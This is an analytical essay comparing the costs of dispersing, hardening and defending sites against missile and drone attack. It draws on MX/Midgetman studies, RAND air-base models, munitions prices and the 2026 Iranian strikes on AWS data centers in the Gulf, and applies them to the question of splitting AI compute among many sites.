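The Congressional Budget Office's *Strategic Defenses* (1989) compares whole forces, each with about 1,580 warheads on land-based missiles and facing an attack by about 2,100 Soviet warheads. It assumes that both countries accept the limits they were then negotiating in the START talks. Its costs are ten-year life-cycle costs in 1990 dollars, so they aren't directly comparable with the 15-year figures above.

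| Force | Ten-year cost | Surviving warheads, with and without early warning | Cost per surviving warhead, with and without early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MX on trains, 300 small missiles with one warhead, 260 Minuteman III in silos | $36 billion | 814 and 346 | $44 million and $103 million |
| 500 small missiles with two warheads, 194 Minuteman III in silos | $36 billion | 920 and 920 | $39 million |
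| 527 Minuteman III in silos | $11 billion | 32 and 32 | $344 million |
| 527 Minuteman III in silos, with 2,200 interceptors | $35 billion | 930 and 930 | $38 million |

The cheapest force to own is by far the most expensive per survivor. Defending its silos with interceptors would make it the cheapest per survivor, but only if the interceptors worked well and could distinguish warheads from decoys. The system would also have violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Congressional Budget Office concluded that mobile missiles gave more certain protection for about the same money.

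It also found that interceptors were a bad way to protect the mobile missiles themselves, because most of the missiles would survive anyway and a defender could not tell which incoming warhead threatened which vehicle. Saving one more warhead with interceptors would cost about $132 million, while buying enough extra small missiles for one more to survive would cost about $36 million.

About 89 percent of the small missiles survive in the 1989 estimate, compared with 13 percent in the 1986 estimate, which assumes an unrestrained Soviet buildup. The dispersal areas are similar in size. Most of the difference comes from the number of warheads available to the attacker, which is 2,100 for all the land-based missiles in the 1989 estimate and 8,500 for the small missiles alone in the 1986 estimate. A treaty limit protected the small missile force more than spending another $73 billion on small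 missiles would have.

A low value ratio gives a force little protection when the attacker has weapons to spare. Against undefended silos, for example, 2,100 Soviet warheads destroy 1,549 American ones, a value ratio of about 0.74, yet the attack wipes out 98 percent of the force.

### Low value and mobility

Midgetman was protected both by carrying only one warhead, which made it a less valuable target, and by being mobile. The cost studies never priced these protections separately, but the CBO's figures and the assumption that an attacker would use two warheads per silo give a rough idea of what each contributed.

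An attacker uses 0.2 warheads for each warhead it destroys on MX missiles in silos, 2 for each one on single-warhead missiles in silos, and about 20 for each one on mobile single-warhead missiles. Spreading the warheads across single-warhead missiles raises the number the attacker uses tenfold, and making those missiles mobile raises it about tenfold again.

A data center can't move, so it can benefit only from low value per site. The nearest equivalent is a single-warhead missile in a silo, which the Scowcroft Commission thought would make "a far less attractive target" than a silo with a large MIRVed missile. The CBO's studies of the small missile assumed that it would be mobile, so their survival rates don't apply to a stationary site.

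The case for the silo version is also weaker in dollars. Midgetman missiles cost about $75 million each to develop and buy. The two Soviet warheads needed to destroy a stationary one would cost $16 million to $22 million at the prices used above. The attacker would use two warheads to destroy one, but the missile destroyed would have cost three to five times as much as the warheads used. A barrage against moving missiles would cost $160 million to $215 million for each one destroyed, so attacking Midgetman would cost more than the missile itself only if it was mobile.

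The comparison is rough, since a silo version would have needed a silo instead of an armored vehicle. The CBO's 1986 paper estimates that 867 MX missiles in existing silos would cost about $27 billion, or $31 million each, and that 680 in new silos of ordinary strength would cost about $85 billion, or $125 million each. Each new silo and everything that came with it would therefore have cost about $94 million, three times as much as the missile.

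Planners had a good reason to count warheads rather than dollars. Both sides had already paid for their warheads, neither could build more during a nuclear war, and what mattered afterward was how many each had left. An attacker firing missiles at computer chips would have to compare dollars, or the time each side would need to replace its losses. Whether a small cluster of chips is worth a strike depends on which measure the attacker uses.

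### The end of Midgetman

According to an official U.S. Space Force history, Reagan authorized full-scale development of the missile in December 1986. Congress soon had doubts about the price. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Strategic Forces at the Brink of START* reports that the Senate nearly killed the program at the end of 1987, but that House and Senate negotiators kept it going for another year. According to the magazine's *The ICBM Problem Rolls On*, President George H. W. Bush proposed a compromise in 1989 in which he would move the 50 existing MX missiles from silos to trains, give up the second 50, and revive the small missile for later.

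Midgetman made its first fully successful flight on April 18, 1991. On September 27, Bush announced nuclear cuts that did not depend on a treaty, though he challenged the Soviet Union to match them. The cuts included ending all work on road-mobile and rail-mobile missiles (Savannah River National Laboratory, 2013). Bush spared the small single-warhead missile itself, but it would no longer be mobile. The Los Angeles Times' *Bush Decides to Spare Midgetman* credits the missile's survival partly to Scowcroft, by then Bush's national security adviser.

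It lasted four more months in that form, until Bush cancelled it in his State of the Union address on January 28, 1992. The National Security Archive gives that date for his second round of cuts. The Space Force history attributes the cancellation to eased tensions after the Cold War. The United States therefore never paid to operate a force of small missiles, and the CBO's costs remained estimates.

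The effort to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles continued without a new missile. START II, which Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, would have banned MIRVed land-based missiles on both sides. It never took effect, and Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The United States retired its last MX in 2005 and by 2014 had reduced every Minuteman III to one warhead. Russia kept its MIRVed land-based missiles and built new ones.

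The American change is easy to undo. The Congressional Budget Office (2020) found that the United States could put stored warheads back on existing missiles fairly quickly if New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, expired, as it did in February 2026. Additional missiles to spread the warheads over would probably not be ready before the late 2030s or early 2040s.

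## Models of conventional attack on dispersed and hardened sites

Conventional weapons cost much less than nuclear ones. American officials estimated that each Soviet warhead on a new missile cost $6 million to $8 million in 1980 dollars, while the U.S. military now pays $35,000 for a one-way attack drone and about $2.6 million for a long-range cruise missile. But a nuclear warhead that reached an MX shelter would almost always have destroyed it. A conventional weapon can miss, or damage part of a large site and leave the rest running, so an attacker may need several for each aim point.

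The attacker can also check which sites survived and strike only those again. If each weapon has a 70 percent chance of destroying a site, an attacker who can't check the results must fire three weapons at every site, or 300 in all, to leave about 3 of 100 sites standing. One who checks after each round fires 100, then 30 at the survivors, then 9, for a total of 139, less than half as many.

Repair favors the defender. If an attacker wants a site out of action for a year and the owner can restore it in three months, the attacker must pay for four attacks instead of one. Each attack causes three months of lost work, plus any permanent losses.

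Air bases are the best-studied case. Like data centers, they stay in one place, are visible to satellites, and hold expensive equipment close together. RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the U.S. Air Force, has modeled attacks on them for about seventy years.

### A hundred missiles against four bases

Stillion and Orletsky (1999), in *Airbase Vulnerability to Conventional Cruise-Missile and Ballistic-Missile Attacks*, asked what a regional power could do to American bases with missile technology then becoming widely available. In their scenario, set around 2007, Iran attacks three bases in Saudi Arabia and one in Qatar, where American aircraft are parked in the open. They calculated that Iran would need 60 ballistic missiles and 38 cruise missiles, costing about $101 million, for a 90 percent chance of destroying each aircraft. A broader attack on the same four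 bases would cost $163 million, about the price of four Russian fighters.

An American fighter cost about $50 million. If the four bases had held only one wing of 72 fighters between them, the smaller attack would have destroyed about $3.2 billion worth of aircraft, for a value ratio of 32. The missile prices were partly guesses, and changing the assumed effect of each warhead moved the total cost between $79 million and $151 million. These uncertainties matter little to the conclusion, because the value ratio would still be above 6 if the missiles cost five times as much. For about $1 billion, Iran could have attacked every parking area between 6 and 12 times, enough to hit replacements as they arrived.

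Stillion and Orletsky estimated that a concrete shelter for one fighter cost about $4 million, so sheltering five wings would cost more than $1.4 billion. If one $2 million missile could destroy a shelter, the cost-exchange ratio would be 2, which favors the attacker. If it took three missiles, the ratio would fall to about 0.7. Which side the ratio favors therefore depends on missile accuracy, which has improved since 1999. But when the value of the fighter inside is counted, an attacker would have to use 27 missiles on each shelter before the value ratio fell to 1.

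Parking the aircraft farther apart also raised the number of missiles needed, but only until each aircraft had to be targeted separately. The same would be true of buildings on a data center campus.

The study also considered spreading a wing over 10 to 15 highway strips, and the extra costs it describes illustrate site overhead well. A wing at one base needs only 7 to 10 ejection-seat specialists, too few to put a full team at every strip. Each strip would need a guarded area almost as large as a main base's, so the wing would have to watch 10 to 15 times as much ground. An attacker with satellite images could still find the strips unless the aircraft kept moving among them.

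For the long term, Stillion and Orletsky preferred longer-range aircraft flying from a few distant, well-protected bases. They expected that building strong shelters and missile defenses at only a few places would limit the expense, but they did not analyze the costs in detail.

### Shelters and dispersal in the Western Pacific

*Concrete Sky*, a 2025 study by Walton and Shugart for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, reports more than 3,000 aircraft shelters at Chinese military airfields, more than twice as many as in the early 2010s. China has 134 air bases within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, with more than 650 hardened shelters and almost 2,000 lighter ones. Since the early 2010s, the United States has added two hardened shelters and 41 lighter ones within the same distance, excluding South Korea.

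Walton and Shugart used these counts to estimate how many shots each side would need to put the other's airfields out of action. China would need about 25 percent fewer shots than the United States if American aircraft could use military airfields in Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Taiwan, and 88 percent fewer if they could use only those in Japan. The difference between these figures depends mostly on which governments would grant the United States access, and hardening airfields would not settle that.

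They also criticize the Pentagon for planning to leave its new B-21 bombers without hardened shelters. A shelter would cost about $30 million and the bomber more than $600 million, so the shelter would pay for itself if it raised the bomber's chance of surviving a war by 5 percentage points. At $2.6 million per missile, an attacker would have to use 12 missiles on the shelter to match its cost. The shelter could therefore be worth buying even though it could easily be a bad purchase by the cost-exchange ratio alone.

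Walton and Shugart want the United States to keep improving its ability to strike Chinese bases, partly so that China will keep spending on defenses. Money spent on defenses can't be spent on missiles. On that view, a defender can win every exchange at its own bases and still lose something, because the attacker has determined how the defender spends its money.

In *Access Denied?* (2025), Anderson and Press modeled a 30-day air war over Taiwan in which the United States deploys 450 fighters and other tactical aircraft. The aviation news outlet FlightGlobal reports the losses they project under different arrangements.

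| Arrangement | Aircraft lost, out of 450 |
|---|---|
| 6 major bases | up to 424 |
| 15 bases | 330 |
| 24 bases | 299 |
| 24 bases, with missile defense and jamming | as few as 201 |
| 24 bases, with missile defense and 300 hardened shelters | 52 |

The first nine extra bases save about 10 aircraft each and the next nine about 3 each, the reverse of the threshold effect in the MX studies. Anderson and Press think China has enough missiles to cover any base in the region that the United States might use, so the bases never come close to outnumbering the missiles. They add that small airfields are more vulnerable than large ones, and that China would quickly find aircraft that moved unless the United States first crippled its surveillance. Quadrupling the number of bases therefore cuts losses by only 29 percent.

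Shelters do much better. FlightGlobal's account of Anderson and Press's results gives no prices, but Stillion and Orletsky's prices allow a rough estimate. At $4 million each, 300 shelters would cost $1.2 billion and save 149 aircraft, or about $8 million per aircraft saved, when a new one cost $50 million. Inflation has raised both prices since. The calculation credits shelters with all the additional aircraft saved once missile defense was in place, so shelters alone might save more or fewer.

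RAND's recent work comes closest to comparing the cost of defending bases with the growth of the attacker's arsenal. *Assessing Progress on Air Base Defense* (Zeigler, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) draws on models that simulate missile attacks and search billions of combinations of defenses for the ones that keep the most aircraft flying at each level of spending. Each extra dollar buys many more flights up to a certain level of spending, after which the gain drops sharply.

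When the attacker adds missiles, the defender has to spend more and gets fewer flights for the money. In Zeigler and colleagues' illustration, the cost of keeping the same number of aircraft flying more than doubles in five years. The curves are notional, and the detailed costs are in an annex closed to the public. The published part still establishes the direction of the change, along with RAND's finding that passive defenses such as shelters, dispersal, spare fuel and quick runway repair are the cheapest way to protect a base. From 2019 to 2024 the United States nevertheless spent an average of $1.2 billion a year on active defenses, which shoot down incoming weapons, and $0.8 billion on passive ones.

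Air bases need a lot of people and supplies, which limits how far an air force can divide them. *Agile Combat Employment Under Fire*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, simulates 30 days of cargo flights among scattered bases. It treats survival as a tradeoff against lost output and the risk that a host country will refuse access. A company that owns data centers in its home country doesn't face that access risk.

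### Prices of drones, missiles and interceptors

CSIS's *Last Rounds?*, an April 2026 study of American munitions, collects many weapon prices from US budget documents. The cheapest long-range weapon is LUCAS, a one-way attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed-136, which costs $35,000 but carries a small warhead. The JASSM, an air-launched cruise missile, costs $2.6 million. The ship-launched Tomahawk costs about the same, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), which restates CSIS's figures.

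Most of a cruise missile's price is for its range. A guided bomb delivers the same 1,000-pound payload as a JASSM cruise missile for less than $100,000, but an aircraft has to carry it close to the target. Air defenses that keep aircraft away can therefore raise the attacker's cost of delivering that payload about 26-fold, even if they never shoot anything down.

Interceptors cost more than most of the weapons they stop. The latest Patriot interceptor costs $3.9 million and the ship-launched SM-3 costs $28.7 million, according to Small Wars Journal. The United States and the Gulf states used air-to-air missiles against Iranian drones in 2026. Of these missiles, the Sidewinder costs $447,000 and the AMRAAM costs $1.03 million.

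These purchase prices differ from the cost of destroying a target. Schuh (2026), a U.S. Air Force major, argues in *From Platform Costs to Campaign Effects* that the Pentagon relies too much on the purchase price of individual systems, which gives little insight into how forces perform in combat. A cruise missile costs 74 times as much as a $35,000 drone, but it would take many more drones to do the same damage to a large building, and the defender can stop some of them with guns. These are also U.S. prices, and an attacker with lower labor costs or larger orders might pay much less.

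### Stocks and yearly production

In a short war, the number of weapons can matter more than their price. The United States used up a large part of several of its weapon stocks in 39 days of fighting Iran, between February 28, 2026 and a ceasefire in April.

| Weapon | Estimated U.S. stock before the war | Share used | Recent yearly production | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomahawk cruise missile | more than 3,100 | about a third | under 200 | more than 1,000 |
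| JASSM cruise missile | roughly 3,300 | about a third | nearly 500 | already near its maximum |
| Patriot interceptor | 2,330 | about 65 percent | about 650, half for allies | 2,000 |
| THAAD interceptor | roughly 380 to 450 | about 38 percent | 96 | 400 |

Most of the production figures come from Park's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. The JASSM production figure is the average number the Air Force bought each year over the past decade, and the stock figure follows from CSIS's estimates of use. The interceptor shares come from a July update described in Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026). THAAD interceptors stop ballistic missiles at longer range than Patriots do.

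The actual munitions stocks are classified. CSIS estimates them by adding up twenty years of deliveries in the budget documents, taking off 5 percent for training and testing, and subtracting reported use. The error can be large. CSIS put Patriot use up to the ceasefire at between 1,060 and 1,430. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* puts the share of THAAD interceptors gone at about half, while the July update puts it at 38 percent.

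Factories can't replace the weapons during a war of ordinary length. The Navy's 2027 budget requests 785 Tomahawks, and the first would arrive in March 2030. Cheaper weapons might come sooner. According to Small Wars Journal's *Part 4* (2026), the Pentagon announced agreements in May 2026 to buy 10,000 low-cost cruise missiles. That would be more than three times the prewar stock of Tomahawks.

These numbers give a rough idea of how many sites a defender would need before the threshold effect helped. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in Iran in 39 days, mostly with short-range weapons once they had destroyed Iran's air defenses. Against a defender whose air defenses had been destroyed, splitting chips among 50 sites, or even 500, would not exhaust the attacker's munitions. If the air defenses still worked, the attacker would have to rely on long-range missiles. The United States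 had several thousand of these and wanted most of them for other purposes.

Estimates for other attackers are much weaker. CSIS reports that Iran launched over 500 ballistic missiles and over 2,000 drones in the first four days of the war. According to Fox News' *US drains critical missile stockpiles Iran war yearslong rebuild looms*, the head of the U.S. Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that Iran still had thousands of both.

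### What interceptors do to the ratio

Active defense raises both costs in the cost-exchange ratio. The defender pays for interceptors at each new site, and the attacker must send extra weapons to replace those the interceptors stop.

Suppose a new site has $30 million of site overhead, and an attacker would use two cruise missiles on it at $2.6 million each. Without a defense, the ratio of the owner's cost to the attacker's is 30 divided by 5.2, or about 5.8. If the owner adds ten Patriot interceptors for $39 million and each stops one missile, the attacker needs twelve missiles, which cost $31.2 million, and the ratio falls to 2.2. Every further interceptor adds $3.9 million to the owner's cost and $2.6 million to the attacker's, so the ratio keeps falling toward 1.5 but never below it, and the site remains more expensive to add than to attack. Against drones at $35,000, each interceptor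 costs 111 times as much as the weapon it stops, so using Patriots on them would make the ratio far worse for the owner. The calculation leaves out the launchers and radar, which would raise the owner's cost further.

Active defense may favor a few large sites, mainly because an owner can divide its chips among many sites but can't divide fixed defense equipment such as a radar. A THAAD battery has one radar and six launchers holding 48 interceptors, and the United States has only eight batteries.

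In a simple model, an owner has two batteries of 48 interceptors each and spreads its chips evenly across its sites. An attacker wants to destroy 90 percent of the chips, and any weapon that gets through destroys a site. If there are two sites, both defended, and every interceptor works, the attacker needs 49 weapons for each site, or 98 in all. If there are 40 sites and the batteries can cover only two of them, the attacker needs only 36 weapons to destroy 36 undefended sites. Without more batteries, the owner would need about 109 sites to force the attacker to use as many weapons as it would against two.

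The comparison depends heavily on how well the interceptors work. If each stops its target 90 percent of the time, one weapon in ten gets through on average, so the attacker can destroy both large sites with about 20 weapons and dispersal is the better choice. But a large site may survive several hits. If it takes five to destroy one, the attacker needs about 83 weapons for the two, and the defended sites are again the better choice. A few large sites make sense only when the defense is very reliable or the sites are hard to destroy, and ideally both.

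Combining defense with dispersal would work better than either alone if there were enough interceptors. Zeigler and colleagues explain that American commands already compete for too few missile defenses, and military bases and allied governments would get them before most data centers. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *ACE's Defensive Blind Spot* warns that without ways to detect and defeat attacks, dispersal "can become exposure by another name". Hardening avoids this shortage because concrete, unlike interceptors, doesn't run out during a war. Hudson Institute's *Thinking Hard About Missile Defense* adds that decoys multiply the effect of hardening, since the attacker may have to treat every possible target as a hardened one. Decoys depend on secrecy, as the MX shell game did.

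### Testing the models against 2026

Iran's attacks on American bases in 2026 were comparable to Stillion and Orletsky's RAND scenario. *The Failure of the Joint Force's Roles and Responsibilities in Missile Defense* (Ellison, 2026) counts 20 American bases and facilities in eight countries that Iran targeted between February 28 and May 5. Iran hit at least 15 U.S. Air Force aircraft. In the RAND model, about 100 missiles destroyed nine-tenths of the aircraft at four bases.

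Several things could explain the difference. The United States and its partners fired many interceptors, which Ellison estimates cost more than $6 billion. Iran aimed many of its weapons elsewhere, and some were less accurate than the model assumed. Crews also had warning and could move their aircraft, whereas the model assumes they stay parked. But Stillion and Orletsky had also predicted that such attacks might force the Air Force to abandon bases within range, and Ellison reports that American forces evacuated most of the bases Iran attacked. Ellison leads a group that campaigns for missile defense, which may bias the account, though $6 billion is plausible given CSIS's estimate of how many Patriots the United States used.

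A data center can't be flown out of danger as an aircraft can, so its owner has fewer ways to make a model's prediction wrong. The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers are more direct evidence about damage to such sites. Every model of this kind still has to assume how often weapons work and how often defenses stop them, and governments keep the real figures secret. Anderson and Press give a range of losses for different levels of Chinese missile accuracy, which shows how much the losses depend on accuracy but not how accurate the missiles are.

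An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, objects more broadly that such models leave one side unable to adapt. Real defenders repair, move and deceive during the attack. The article also points out that a missile used on one target is unavailable for another.

The models mostly leave out the opportunity cost of using a weapon. A Tomahawk costs $2.6 million, but an American planner who fired one after the Iran war would also have used up a missile that the Navy could not replace until about 2030 and might need against China. For a state short of long-range missiles, the real cost of covering one more compute site could be several times the purchase price of the weapons, which would lower both the cost-exchange ratio and the value ratio. For a state with thousands of cheap drones and no better use for them, the purchase price may be close to the whole cost.

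## The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers

On March 1, 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, an Iranian drone attack set fire to an Amazon data center in the United Arab Emirates. Within a day, drones had also knocked out a second Amazon site in the UAE and one in Bahrain. *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) describes this as probably the first deliberate air attack on data centers in a war. Several numbers needed to compare the two sides' costs are still missing.

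### How the outages unfolded

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, rents computing power and storage to other organizations. It groups its data centers into regions, each with at least three availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network connections. The UAE region has three zones. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over.

The most detailed record is AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), a public log of the company's outages. The first UAE zone failed at about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, and the second about 17 hours later, on the morning of March 2. AWS began investigating the failures in the second UAE zone and in Bahrain within about three minutes of each other. Some press accounts, including Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, date all three strikes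 to March 1, which is correct only in American time.

AWS first reported a "localized power issue". Five hours after the first strike, it said that "objects" had hit the site, and about a day and a half after that strike, it confirmed drone strikes. Drones had hit the two UAE sites directly, and a drone that struck nearby had damaged the Bahrain site. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power, and water from firefighting caused further damage.

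Accounts of later strikes are less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reports that Iran hit the sites several times with drones and missiles. AWS confirms that a second Bahrain zone failed in April, which took the whole region out of service, but it does not give the date or the weapon used. The company had begun updating affected customers privately on March 3, and it posted nothing about either region to the public log until April 30. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* reports that Iranian state media also published a list of "enemy" infrastructure tied to American companies, including Nvidia and Palantir, but it reports no strikes on those two companies.

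AWS's estimates of the recovery time kept growing.

| Date | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| March 1 | Recovery is several hours away |
| March 2 | Recovery will take at least a day |
| April 30 | Restoring normal operations will take several months in both regions |
| September 15 | Data and resources held only in the first UAE zone, or only in the Bahrain region, are lost for good |

In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, the log still listed both regions as disrupted. If the sites had been repaired quickly, Iran would have had to pay for more strikes to keep them out of service, but a few strikes were enough to cause a very long outage. Physical damage may not explain the whole outage. AWS also warned that conditions in the region were unpredictable, and an owner has little reason to install new servers where it expects another attack. A threat of further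 strikes could therefore lengthen an outage at almost no cost to the attacker.

### What the strikes cost each side

The outages disrupted several large UAE banks, payment companies and the ride-hailing and delivery service Careem. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 AWS services were affected. Dawn's *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that 37 services in the UAE were still listed as disrupted at the end of April. By November, AWS's log listed more than 100 in the UAE alone, including Bedrock and SageMaker, which customers use to run and train AI models. These counts depend on how AWS classifies its services, so they are a poor measure of damage.

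Amazon waived all usage charges in the UAE region for March, according to an email quoted on longform.social, and had suspended billing in both regions by April 30. daily.dev's *Amazon stuck with months of repairs after drone strikes on data centers*, a summary of an Ars Technica report, puts the waived charges at $150 million by then. Yahoo Finance's *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers* attributes the same figure to Forbes and adds that insurance did not cover the damage. The two reports may share a source. The $150 million consists of customer credits and excludes the cost of wrecked buildings and equipment.

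The $150 million is a small sum for Amazon, equal to about seven hours of AWS revenue at the third-quarter annual rate of $184 billion (Amazon, 2026). AWS's sales grew 39.3 percent that quarter, while both Gulf regions were still impaired.

Amazon has not published an estimate of the physical damage. The main statements in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter have no separate line for it. Even a $1 billion loss would have been a quarter of 1 percent of the $397 billion of property and equipment on its books. Amazon could also have recorded some of the loss later, since it did not declare the permanent losses until September.

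The closest public price for the attacking drones is $35,000, for the American copy of Iran's Shahed-136. AWS has not said what type of drone hit its sites, and Iran's own costs may be lower. At $35,000 each, the charges Amazon waived by the end of April would buy about 4,300 drones. Iran launched about 2,000 drones at all its targets in the first four days of the war, and these would have cost about $70 million, less than half of the waived charges. This comparison leaves out later drones and any missiles, but only a small part of Iran's effort can have gone into the data centers, because it was also attacking airports, hotels, oil and gas facilities and American bases.

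If Iran sent 100 drones at each of the four zones that failed, the drones would have cost $14 million, and the value ratio, counting only waived charges, would be about 11. The true ratio could be much higher, since the charges leave out buildings, servers and customers' losses. It could be somewhat lower, because Amazon saved electricity and other running costs while the sites were down.

A more extreme comparison comes from Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the power company Constellation, who asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out, a ratio of 4 million to 1. Neither number applies to the Gulf strikes, because AWS has not said what the struck sites were worth and a small warhead would not normally destroy everything on a $20 billion campus.

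The public record also doesn't show how often such attacks fail. The known cases all caused outages, and a drone that missed a data center or was shot down on the way would probably have gone unreported. The figure of 100 drones per zone is therefore a guess about the attacker's effort, and the strikes can't be used to estimate the kill probability in the conventional models.

Iran may not have cared how the cost of its drones compared with the cost of the damage. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts American military work there. AWS declined to comment, and Kahn reports that nobody knows whether the strikes affected military computing. An Air Force contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that classified government work stays in U.S.-only facilities, although contractors' data may have been affected. Even if the strike had little military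 value, it may still have served a political purpose. Elisa Ewers of the Council on Foreign Relations told Axios that Iran was showing it could raise the cost of fighting it in many ways. A state with that aim might attack a data center even if the drones cost more than the damage.

### Why three zones were not enough

After the first strike, the zones worked roughly as AWS intended. Customers who had spread their applications across zones kept running, and S3, the main storage service, operated normally. But demand moved to the two remaining zones, and within about five hours AWS warned customers that new machines might take longer to obtain. Some network functions also failed across the region.

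The second strike left only one of the region's three zones working. Customers could not start new machines anywhere in the region, and S3 had high failure rates, although machines already running in the third zone should have been unaffected. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that losing two zones together defeated the standard recovery plans, which assume that the other zones will be available. For customers who depended on shared services, the region kept much less than a third of its usefulness.

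The United States could have launched any surviving MX missile regardless of what happened to the others. But a service that needs two of its three zones stops completely when it loses two, so an attacker doesn't have to strike the third.

Running a service across three zones, any two of which can support it, protects it well against accidents but poorly against an attacker who can reach every zone. If each zone independently has a 1 percent chance of failing, the service fails about 0.03 percent of the time, far less often than it would at a single site. If an attacker has a 70 percent chance of disabling each zone, the service fails 78 percent of the time, more often than it would at a single site.

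The UAE region could keep providing full service after losing two of its three zones only if each zone could carry the entire load, so the owner would need three times as much equipment as the service uses. With twelve zones, losing two would leave ten, and the owner would need only 1.2 times as much. But if the attacker could disable eight of the twelve, the owner would again need three times as much. Adding zones saves money only if the attacker's munitions stock doesn't grow with them, and each zone also adds site overhead.

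Placing the zones farther apart would probably not have helped much. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometers of each other so that they can exchange data with very little delay (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). That separation protects against a fire or a local power cut, but Iran disabled sites in Bahrain and the UAE, which are several hundred kilometers apart, on the same morning. Customers had to move their work out of Iran's range to escape the attack.

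### Moving work to other regions

AWS told customers to use regions in Europe, the United States or Asia, allowing for any rules on where their data had to stay. Careem moved overnight. By September, AWS reported that most customers of the UAE region had resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. Customers who had kept their only copy in the first UAE zone lost their data.

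Both the UAE and Bahrain regions lost two zones. In the UAE, the second zone failed 17 hours after the first. In Bahrain, it failed the following month, after most customers had left, so the losses were far less harmful. Dispersal can therefore help an owner even when the attacker eventually hits enough sites, provided the attacks take long enough and customers have somewhere else to go.

Customers could move elsewhere partly because the Gulf was a small part of AWS's business. If the $150 million covered about two months of charges in both regions, they brought in roughly $900 million a year, or about half a percent of AWS's current sales. The estimate is crude, since some customers had already left and AWS may not have waived every charge. AWS has 39 regions, and the others could absorb a loss of that size, but they might not be able to absorb the loss of a region that held a large share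 of the company's AI chips.

Ukraine made a similar move on a national scale. In *The coming compute war in Ukraine*, published by the Atlantic Council think tank, Kaluderovic (2026) reports that by mid-2022, a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine had moved more than ten petabytes (ten million gigabytes) of data to the cloud from ministries, universities, companies and individuals. The move kept the government's records out of reach of Russian missiles but left Ukraine dependent on network connections that Russia could try to disrupt.

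Storing data abroad protects it only if the attacker is unwilling to strike the country that holds it. Russia would have had to widen the war to hit Ukraine's data in Western countries. Iran did strike third countries, so an American company's servers in the Gulf were not safe.

Data is also much easier to move than computing power. A government can copy its records and keep the original, but a company protecting its chips has to move them or buy more. Kaluderovic gives no cost for the Ukrainian migration, and even an exact figure would not establish the cost of dispersing chips.

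Ukraine's power system might have been a better comparison, because generators, like chips, are physical equipment that owners can concentrate or spread out. Russian strikes have destroyed about nine gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly half of what Ukraine had before the war, and millions of people have lost power. Kaluderovic does not say what it would cost to replace large plants with many small generators, or how many of the small ones would survive. Ukraine's experience shows the danger of relying on large plants, but without those figures readers cannot judge whether dispersal would be worth the cost.

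The article prices one kind of small compute site. A server node for coordinating a battalion's drones might cost $2 million, or $5 million with hardening, backup power and cooling, so the site overhead would be $3 million, one and a half times the price of the computers. If the attacker used a $2.6 million cruise missile that always worked, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 1.15, slightly in the attacker's favor, and the value ratio would be about 1.9. Kaluderovic elsewhere prices a node at $3 million, which would lower the value ratio to about 1.15. These rough estimates are for a military system, and some of the nodes would be in mobile containers that an attacker would first have to find. Still, the estimates suggest that overhead can exceed the value of the computers when a site is very small.

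### Cloud regions and AI training clusters

Cloud customers run many separate jobs, most of which can restart on ordinary machines elsewhere. Training a large AI model uses thousands of connected chips at once, so an owner who lost a training cluster would need another of similar size and might have none idle. But a company training a model can accept a delay that a bank could not. If it has saved a recent copy of the partly trained model at another site, it loses only the work done since then, plus the time needed to find more chips.

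AI companies were also planning Gulf sites much larger than a typical cloud zone. Kahn reports that the planned Stargate UAE campus in Abu Dhabi would be the largest AI facility outside the United States. Such a campus would put more value in one place than AWS had in any of its zones, but a few drones might disable a smaller share of it. AWS has not published the size of the damaged sites or the number of drones that reached them, so we can't reliably estimate from the Gulf strikes how much of a larger campus the same attack would disable.

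## What it costs to split AI compute among more sites

There is much more public information on data center costs than on strikes, because brokers, consultants and research groups regularly publish what it costs to build and run a site. None of them estimates the cost of an extra aim point, since companies have so far had little reason to divide their chips among sites for protection. Estimating it requires separating the costs that depend on the number of chips from the costs that each new site adds.

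### The price of a megawatt

Analysts measure the size of data centers by electric power. The figures here are per megawatt (MW) of IT power, the power that reaches the computers. Cooling and other overheads typically add about 30 percent to that power. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centers using satellite images and building permits. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates a typical cost of $44 million per MW. About $30 million of that buys IT hardware, mostly AI servers, and $14 million pays for everything else.

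CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024*, a newsletter article about a 2026 guide by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, breaks down the cost of a new site without its chips. Applying those shares to the $14 million gives a rough cost for each part.

| What the money buys | Cost per MW of IT power |
|---|---|
| Chips, servers and other IT hardware | $30 million |
| Power equipment | $2.9 million |
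| Buildings and sitework | $2.4 million |
| Allowance for unexpected costs | $2.2 million |
| Land | $1.0 million |
| Everything else, including cooling | $5.5 million |

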